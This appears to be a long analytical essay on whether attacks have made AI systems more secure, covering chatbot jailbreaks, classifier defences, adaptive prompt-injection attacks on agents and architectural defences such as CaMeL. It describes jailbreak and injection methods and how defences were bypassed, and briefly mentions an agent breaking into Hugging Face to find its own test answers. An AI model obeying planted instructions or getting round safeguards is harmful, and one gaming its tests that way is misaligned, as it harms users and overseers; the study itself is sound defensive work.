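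Defences have changed less. The leading CIFAR-10 model still depends on adversarial training, though it uses far more data and computing power than models did in 2017. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports another add-on, which raised one small network's accuracy under a combination of attacks by 5 percentage points but slightly lowered its accuracy on unaltered images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines practical protection, proof and the ability to work on large models.

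Researchers also do not automatically adopt better testing methods. When researchers tested twelve defences for language models in 2025, they found that the designers had again evaluated them with attacks that were too weak. The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's survey date from 2024. Progress may have stalled because further gains are expensive, or because many researchers have moved on to language models.

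## Chatbot jailbreaks

Few criminals had a reason to attack image classifiers, but many people want to get around a chatbot's rules. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Some users try it for fun or prize money, but developers worry most about the few who want help with a biological or chemical weapon, or with breaking into computers. People have been trying since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the companies behind the leading chatbots have the money to respond. If attacks make learned systems more secure, four years should have been enough to make jailbreaking harder.

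### What developers added

Developers first relied on refusal training. People compared a model's answers, and developers trained the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred, including refusals of harmful requests. When users found a way around this, developers added the new attack to the training examples, with a refusal as the correct answer. This resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers but is weaker, because developers trained mostly on known attacks.

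Later, companies added separate classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block anything that looks dangerous. They also monitor accounts. OpenAI combines refusals and classifiers with detection after the event, and is stricter with accounts it considers higher risk. Several companies pay bounties for jailbreaks, and some search for jailbreaks themselves. For GPT-5.6, released in mid-2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search.

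The search was for universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden requests in a subject. They matter more than single lapses because an attacker can reuse them on new questions with little extra work.

### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, with its staff posing as attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. In both tests, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. The first took ten minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as much effort for about the same result.

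The AI Security Institute attributes the increased difficulty of jailbreaking to extra layers of defence and to companies putting more effort into finding and repairing universal jailbreaks. It expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours. But it does not name the two systems, and two tests cannot establish a trend. The institute had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. By late 2025 the best defences had therefore raised the effort needed for a jailbreak from almost nothing to about a day of an expert's time.

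### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's defence has the most detailed public record. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answers. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable, and used it to generate many artificial training examples. When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for users to supply them.

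The first version added 23 per cent to the compute needed to run the model and refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it hard to use widely. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic tested three successors in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Red-teamers had beaten the earlier design partly because neither filter saw the whole conversation. In response to this class of attacks, the first successor changed the design to a single classifier that reads the question and answer together, which took 50 per cent more compute to run.

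The next two versions reduced the cost by screening everything cheaply and sending only suspicious conversations to a better classifier. In the final version the screening is done by a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the model has already calculated while writing its answer. For each word or part of a word, the probe computes

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of the model's internal signals, W and b are weights learned in training, and σ turns the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word or part of a word, against 8 billion for a small separate model. The system averages the score over neighbouring words so that one odd word does not trigger it. About 5.5 per cent of traffic goes to the second classifier, and the system combines the two scores with nearly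 equal weights. The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Red-teamers competing for bounties tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

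| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, earlier filters = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

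The last version is clearly cheaper, and would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of running a model if the earlier filters still added 23 per cent. The new design explains less of the fall in false refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, than those figures suggest, because Anthropic's later version of the old design had already cut the rate to 0.073 per cent.

The gain in security is real but harder to measure, because the counts are small. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk attacks, and chance alone would reduce that to one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The three new versions together give stronger evidence, with eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. But the versions protected different models, and Anthropic changed the bounties and questions, so some of the difference may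 come from the tests.

The time attackers spent shows a similar pattern. Four attacks on the earlier filters got answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. One attack did the same against the single classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found such an attack on the last two versions, although red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final one. The person who found the final version's only high-risk attack needed 30 hours. The 1,736-hour total may be more useful to a company estimating how often its defence will fail, but a determined expert would care more about the 30 hours.

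Some attackers are also stronger than bounty hunters. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools. As with curl's empty bug list, a good result against one group of attackers is weak evidence of security against a better-equipped one.

Jailbreaks can also lower the quality of the answers an attacker gets. Two attacks of the kind that beat the earlier filters cut a model's score on a set of hard science questions from 74 per cent to 49 per cent in one case and 32 per cent in the other. The wide gap between the two suggests that a better attack could reduce quality less, and the UK institute's experts lost very little quality.

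### Prices from $58 to more than $14,000

Other developers could copy these defences, but not all of them have. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding one that worked in every subject tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same tools would cost more than $14,000.

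The tests behind these prices understate what a skilled attacker could achieve. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the roughly 1,500 attacks were deliberately not the hardest possible test, since none of them adapted to the model's replies. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The $14,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker would need. The low prices are more reliable, because a working attack proves that a model is vulnerable.

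Every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class that some developer already defends against, so the difference between $58 and $14,000 reflects what companies chose to spend. The UK institute reached the same conclusion by comparing models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. Ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

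The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and that the US government restricted it on 12 June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak, and the model returned on 1 July. The restriction gave Anthropic a stronger reason to make a quick repair than most attacks on software give a company. It is unknown whether the repair covered more than that one jailbreak. Fable 5 did well in FAR.AI's test four weeks later, but nobody ran the same test in June, so there is no earlier result to compare it with.

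### How far persistence gets an attacker

In late 2026, jailbreaks still occasionally worked on the leading models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public jailbreaking contests with cash prizes. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that between 16 and 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times. About three quarters of the participants never succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

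If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The last column shows how many attempts would give an attacker at least an even chance.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, public contest | 0.3% | 231 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 24 |
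| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 11 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, public contest | 11.4% | 6 |

The formula wrongly assumes that attempts are independent. Attackers learn from failures, and some requests may never succeed however often someone repeats them. The formula still shows why monitoring accounts matters, since a company has 50 chances to notice an attacker who has to make 50 suspicious requests.

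These rates measure something different from Anthropic's much lower figure of five high-risk attacks per million attempts. Gray Swan counts single successes, while Anthropic's red-teamers needed one attack that produced detailed answers to most of a list of questions.

### Dangerous topics and ordinary ones

Companies have concentrated their defenses on the subjects they fear most. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's work, put the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Some classifiers cover only one subject. Biological weapons are also easier to block than most subjects, because few people have an innocent reason to ask about them in detail. Computer security is harder to block, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

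Defences against cyber misuse have nonetheless improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber-misuse jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent within one generation. OpenAI chose the tests, and the figures seem to cover only the model's own refusals, without the surrounding classifiers.

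Strict defences inconvenience legitimate users, and the average refusal rate over all traffic hides this. Most chatbot users never mention viruses or toxins, so a filter that refuses 0.05 per cent of all requests can still get in the way of biologists. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, regularly tests a range of models on 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts in October and 57 per cent in early November. Some of these harmless prompts are close to the boundary with dangerous ones, so the figures don't show how the model handles everyday biology questions. But because it declined more than half of the harmless prompts in October, the model was harder to misuse then partly because it was less useful.

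### Models that nobody can patch

All of these defences depend on the developer running the model on its own machines. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which anyone can download and change. A user can cheaply train away the refusals and run the model without the classifiers, and the developer can't withdraw or repair downloaded copies. Davies estimated that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak.

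Old, vulnerable copies of ordinary software also stay in use, and WannaCry spread through Windows machines that had not been patched. But the owner of an unpatched machine is harmed by the flaw and would normally want it fixed, while someone who misuses an open-weight model has their own copy and wants it to stay as it is. Even perfect automatic updates would not help, so the developer can apply what it learns from repeated attacks only to the next release.

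The AI Security Institute found that two of the strongest open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Safeguards on a leading closed model may therefore keep a dangerous ability out of general reach for only about half a year. The institute considers that delay worthwhile because governments and companies can use it to prepare.

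One possible structural defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has nothing to reveal. In 2025 the institute reported early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning a harmful skill while preserving harmless ones, but said it was unclear how precisely the method works in practice. The method would be hard to apply to computer security, where harmful and harmless skills overlap so much.

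### The argument that progress cannot be measured

Some of the researchers who broke the image defences doubt that the field is advancing at all. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field moved from image classifiers to language models. The 2026 version is titled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

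A harmful answer has no formal definition, unlike a wrong label on a picture, and there is no natural limit on what a user may type. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the answers, but it can be wrong, and a defence that works like the judge will score well even where both are wrong.

The search for attacks has also become less systematic. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the gradient is much less useful for finding attacks than it was for images, and in 2025 human experts still found the strongest ones. Defenders have neither a clear goal nor a limit on the attacker, so they cannot prove a guarantee like the radius in randomised smoothing. Companies also change their hosted models without announcing it, which makes earlier tests hard to repeat.

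Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case, which is what an attacker looks for.

The measured gains partly answer this. The institute timed how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak, so its figures are close to the worst case, and that time rose about fortyfold, from ten minutes to seven hours. Anthropic's red-team programme also avoids the problem of definition by using eight fixed questions and comparing each answer with an unprotected model's. Rando and colleagues themselves recommend working on narrow, well-defined problems like this. Automated search has also improved, and FAR.AI's toolkit found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the two weaker models.

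Their argument about evaluation is stronger. Anthropic, FAR.AI and the UK institute each define a successful jailbreak differently, so nobody can combine their figures into one series from 2022 to 2026. An Anthropic model became more permissive in November 2026, between two of SecureBio's regular tests, so a single test in October would have been outdated within weeks. Designers also still test published defences too weakly, as the twelve defences from 2025 showed. The title of the 2026 paper overstates the case, because a few companies have made jailbreaks on a few subjects take much more effort. But no one has shown that the effort required will keep rising, or can say how much a more skilled attacker than those who have tried would need.

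### Starting again with each model

Most of OpenBSD's code stayed the same from one release to the next, so earlier fixes carried over. A new language model has new weights, and its developer has to train refusals into it again. The developer can reuse past attacks as training and test data, but training on them may not produce the same behaviour in the new model.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lost a defence in this way before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing an early version, received in October, with the biological classifiers switched off to see what the model would refuse by itself. It refused 2.1 per cent of requests on a test where earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused them all. In some of the other cases it replaced the dangerous material with something harmless before helping, which reduced the direct risk.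 SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and by 6 November OpenAI had supplied a version that again refused every request. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

Versions with the full set of safeguards refused every request, because the classifiers blocked those the model itself did not refuse. SecureBio points out that the model's own refusals still matter, because jailbreaks can defeat classifiers and companies switch them off for some trusted customers. Without the outside test, the new model might have been released with one layer of protection instead of the two its predecessor had.

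Separate classifiers are easier to reuse with new models. Anthropic put filters of the same basic kind in front of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, and the written rules and artificial examples do not depend on any particular model. The probe that made the defence practical by reducing its computing needs is harder to reuse. It reads the internal signals of the model it protects, so Anthropic has to train a new one for each model. Developers can automate the retraining, but they still have to test each new probe from scratch because the new model may arrange its signals differently.

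## Prompt injection against AI agents

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that an AI system will read while it works for the user. A jailbreak, by contrast, comes from the user. The harm from a prompt injection depends on what the system can do. A chatbot that summarises web pages may produce a bad summary, while an agent, which uses a language model to operate tools such as email and payment services, could delete files or send private documents to a stranger.

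### One stream of text

Suppose Maria asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One is from a stranger and ends with a line telling any assistant that reads it to add "water the plants" to the calendar. The assistant's software joins the developer's instructions, Maria's request and the emails into one sequence and passes it to the model, which predicts what text should come next. Developers have trained the model to follow instructions, and nothing in the sequence forces it to treat the stranger's line differently from Maria's request, so it may well add the reminder.

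Web programmers had a similar problem with SQL, the language many websites use to query their databases. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can change the command by typing a fragment of SQL. This attack is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent it. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database can only treat that text as a value.

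In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described in December 2025 how that remedy spread. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of break-ins led to safer default settings, and the attack is now rare on websites. Few examples from conventional software fit the claim that attacks make technology secure better than this one.

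David C doubts that the pattern will repeat with prompt injection. In a database engine, executing instructions and storing data are different operations, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers can mark which text is data, train the model to prioritise real instructions, or screen for attacks, but these methods add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none built in. He is most sceptical of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

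David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, an outsider tricks a program into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he expects some risk to remain in any language model and advises developers to limit the damage. He writes that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

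Although this argument shows that current models offer no guarantee against prompt injection, it does not establish how often an attack will succeed. A model that followed planted instructions once in a billion attempts might be secure enough for most purposes.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

By 2025, researchers had published many defences that they claimed kept attackers' success rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of these defences, against both prompt injection and jailbreaks, using adaptive attacks as earlier researchers had on defences for image classifiers.

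Each attack was a loop of proposing text, scoring the result, keeping what worked and trying again. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways. One used the model's gradients, which were unreliable for text. Another trained an attacking model by trial and error, and a third had a language model vary the best attempts so far. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 human participants.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
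|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Repeats the user's request, marks trusted text or adds protective wording | Above 95% against all three |
| Training on known attacks | Adjusts the model using examples of attacks | 96% to 100% against all three |
| Detectors | A second model screens the text | Above 90% against three, 71% against PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Tests whether the text has diverted the model from its task | 95% against MELON, and a bypass in every case against Data Sentinel |

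Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. MetaSecAlign, one of the trained defences, had reported a 2 per cent attack success rate on a standard benchmark, but the adaptive attack reached 96 per cent on the same kind of task. Two of the prompting defences held fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1 per cent. The 95 per cent success rate against MELON was for an attacker who knew its design, but an attacker without that knowledge still reached 76 per cent.

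These percentages describe what a determined attacker can eventually achieve. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power and let their search see the detectors' confidence scores. They accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers. Human attackers still did better than automated search. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human contestants between them broke every one.

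Seven months earlier, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had reported attacks that got past eight defences with success rates above 50 per cent. One detector caught 61 per cent of the original attacks but only 1 to 10 per cent of the adapted ones. The models were small and the attackers could see their internal workings, so the results are weaker evidence about commercial agents.

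Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, used larger commercial models and attackers that saw only the defender's replies. In 945 contests across 21 scenarios, one model attacked another for up to 15 rounds, and only the attacker retained information from earlier rounds. Depending on the defender, attackers succeeded in 0 to 1 per cent of contests in the first round and in 7.9 to 16.8 per cent by round 15, when the rates were still rising. In a separate check on three scenarios, attackers won 13 of 36 contests when they had a memory of their earlier attempts and none of 36 when they did not.

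An attacker can often test an attack before using it. Someone who wants to mislead Maria's assistant can open an account with the same provider and experiment there. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of inputs, the sequences worked again 67 per cent of the time on the same model but only 12 per cent of the time on a different one. The victim may therefore see only the finished attack, although the provider could still notice the tests.

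### Training attackers and defenders together

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks fails for language models, as it did for image classifiers. Several groups have instead built systems in which attacks and defences improve together.

An early example, *AEGIS* (2025), protects an automatic grader from submissions containing planted text that raises their score. It alternates between improving the attacking text against a fixed defence and improving the defence against the best attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) uses self-play, in which an attacking model helps train the model it attacks.

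In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) first showed why known attacks make poor training material. They rewrote 48 attacks from a benchmark, keeping the attacker's goal but making the planted request look like a normal part of the job and take effect several steps later. The attacks' success rate rose from 6 to 21 per cent against MetaSecAlign and from 8 to 54 per cent against a detector called TSGuard.

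Their own system searches for successful attacks that the defending agent is slow to notice, then trains the agent on them. The agent earns separate rewards for rejecting the planted request and for finishing the user's task, because otherwise it could score well by refusing everything. The attack success rate fell from 36.4 to 4.2 per cent across three benchmarks. This is a large improvement, but Nasr and colleagues had broken defences with better benchmark scores.

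Other results look more like an arms race. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), the first attacker succeeded 56 per cent of the time against the original defender. After both sides trained, the final attacker succeeded 93 per cent of the time against the original defender and 50 per cent against the final defender. The defender had improved a great deal, but so had the attacker, which left the defender only slightly better off than at the start.

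The success rate can also hide what the attacker gives up to succeed. *CHASE* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender on jailbreaks for three rounds, and the attacker's success rate rose each round, from 51 to 76 per cent. But its successful attempts became less convincing, with their average rating falling from 4.8 to 2.4 out of 5.

The defender may also forget old attacks while learning new ones, as the spam filter of 2004 did. *CoER* (2026) keeps earlier attackers among the defender's opponents, which should reduce that risk.

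*Self-Evolving Defense* defends an agent without changing the model's weights. After each harmful episode, a judging model diagnoses what went wrong, and the system writes a general rule that it shows to the agent in later, similar tasks. This is close to Böhme's proposal to learn the most general lesson from every successful attack. On one benchmark, the method cut the success rate of prompt injections from 49 to 0.4 per cent, but those attacks were fixed in advance. The paper tested adaptive attackers only on jailbreaks.

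### When co-evolution is only chance

When an attacker and a defender both learn, the results are easy to misread. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, put a deliberately minimal defence in front of a language model for thirty rounds. The defence scored 100 per cent without blocking anything, because the model refused every attack on its own.

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of code review in which an attacking model hides a vulnerability in a change to a program and a defending model inspects the change. In one experiment, the models' weights stayed fixed, and each side learned only by keeping notes on which tactics had worked. Twenty of the 36 rounds contained a real vulnerability.

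| Rounds | Vulnerable changes | Changes that got past the defender |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 6 | 2 (33%) |
| 13–24 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 25–36 | 7 | 2 (29%) |

Pahwa and colleagues do not treat the curve as evidence that the attacker learned to evade the defender or that the defender then caught up, because an attacker that never learned would sometimes produce the same pattern. The attacker succeeded in 9 of 20 cases, or 45 per cent. In simulations with a constant 45 per cent chance of success, 28 per cent of runs showed swings at least as large. The defender caught the last three vulnerable changes, but at the same constant rate this would happen by luck with probability 0.55³, or about 17 per cent.

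Their main system, which does change the weights, provides better evidence. A reviewer trained against an adapting attacker reached 64.8 per cent balanced accuracy on unfamiliar programs, compared with 60.8 per cent for one trained against a fixed attacker and 50 per cent for guessing. So training against an adapting opponent can improve a defender, at least in code review, but the gain was only four percentage points.

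### How the newest models perform

When researchers replay attacks that people devised for Gray Swan's public prompt injection contest, recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fall for fewer than 1 per cent. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from November, examines whether this low rate means the problem is solved.

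The attacker consisted of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes, could see one another's best attempts and had up to 320 tries between them. The 100 scenarios used harmless goals, such as getting an assistant to record somebody's blood pressure while it was booking a tutoring session. A model may refuse a harmful request because it is harmful, even after mistaking it for the user's own, so using harmless requests lets the test measure only whether the model makes that mistake.

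| Target model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 tries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Strongest attacker, all tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 92% | 99% | 99% |

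The figures are the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once. Gemini 4 Argon is clearly harder to attack than the others, so developers can make progress by improving the model. But a tester with only the weaker attacker would have reported that no attack on it succeeded, whereas Gemini 4 Argon, used as the attacker, succeeded in a third of the scenarios. Better models therefore help attackers as well as defenders.

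Google switched off the safeguards that normally surround its models, so the risk to customers should be lower than in the test. In a smaller test with the safeguards on, a different attacker with malicious goals and only 25 tries succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. The tests differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap is due to the safeguards. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should not rely on hardening the model alone.

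### Limits that do not depend on the model

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to stop a model from revealing a secret, using an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it. Such a check is possible because the developer knows what the secret looks like. A check that recognises an unwanted calendar entry is much harder to write.

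CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies the idea to a whole agent. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to forward to her accountant the report that Tom sent yesterday. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, the system works as follows.

1. A planning model reads Maria's request and none of her emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find Tom's message, take the report, look up the accountant's address, send the report there.
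2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes every call to the email service.
3. If the program needs information from untrusted text, such as which attachment is the report, a second, quarantined model extracts it. This model can return a value but cannot give the planning model instructions.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
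5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

If a stranger has planted a line in Tom's email asking for other files, the planning model never receives it and the program has no step that would carry it out. The programmer Simon Willison had already proposed separating the two models this way. But separation alone is not enough, because an attacker can still change the data that goes into a correct step. If Maria had asked the assistant to send the report to "the address in Tom's email", planted text could have supplied a different address. CaMeL's tags record that the address came from an email, so a policy can block sending a private file to it.

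The result resembles a parameterised query, because the planning model fixes the commands in advance and the stranger's text can only supply values. CaMeL draws this boundary outside the model, and David C is right that nobody can draw it inside. Planted text cannot add a step to the plan or cause a call that the policy forbids, even if it completely misleads the quarantined model. As with seL4, the guarantee is only as good as the policies and the software that enforces them. It also doesn't prevent a stranger's text from making a summary false.

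CaMeL is less flexible because its planning model has to commit to a plan before it knows what the emails contain, which makes open-ended requests such as "deal with whatever Tom needs" difficult. Somebody also has to write the policies. *Self-Evolving Defense* measured a similar trade-off in DRIFT, another design that restricts tools and isolates untrusted text. On one benchmark, DRIFT cut attack success from 49 to 4 per cent, and the agent's completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 90 to 87 per cent. On a second, attack success fell from 33 to 2 per cent, but completion fell from 73 to 28 per cent, which would make the agent hard to sell. These figures come from a competing method's tests on one model, and CaMeL's results may differ.

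Later work tries to strengthen the guarantee or reduce the labour. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python is too loose, because features such as values that change type as the program runs make it hard to prove in advance where data will go. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, to check plans before they run. Of two separate designs, FIDES also tracks the flow of information, and Conseca has a language model write the policies.

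A much simpler rule, which needs no special interpreter, is that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. David C credits the rule to an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant that has opened a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was entitled to do.

### Who is applying the pressure

Prompt injection already happens outside laboratories. Kurakin and colleagues mention a case, covered in the press, in which researchers hid instructions in their papers so that AI reviewers would praise them. David C writes that people regularly report attacks on systems that use generative AI, but in December 2025 he still described a wave of breaches like the one caused by SQL injection as something that might follow. Some incidents with agents have other causes. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was apparently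 looking for the answers to its own test, not following instructions planted by an attacker.

Most of the documented pressure has therefore come from researchers, and it has changed what they build. Five of CaMeL's ten designers, including Carlini and Tramèr, also helped break the twelve defences, in a study that came out about seven months after CaMeL. By the time they worked on CaMeL, Carlini and Tramèr had spent years breaking image defences that relied on a trained model to protect itself, and CaMeL is designed to work even when the model fails. Official advice has moved in the same direction. David C refers his readers to both papers and tells them to put fixed, non-AI limits on what a system can do.

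For products, much of the work published in 2026 still tries to make the model itself more resistant, which goes further than a point fix but does not remove the class of attack. This preference is understandable because a strict design takes away some of the freedom that makes an agent useful, whereas Android's engineers found that a memory-safe language eventually made their work faster. Companies will probably accept that loss of freedom first where a single mistake is expensive, such as in payments, and elsewhere only after breaches start to drive customers away. The equivalent change for SQL injection took about a decade, even though websites lost almost nothing by adopting parameterised queries.
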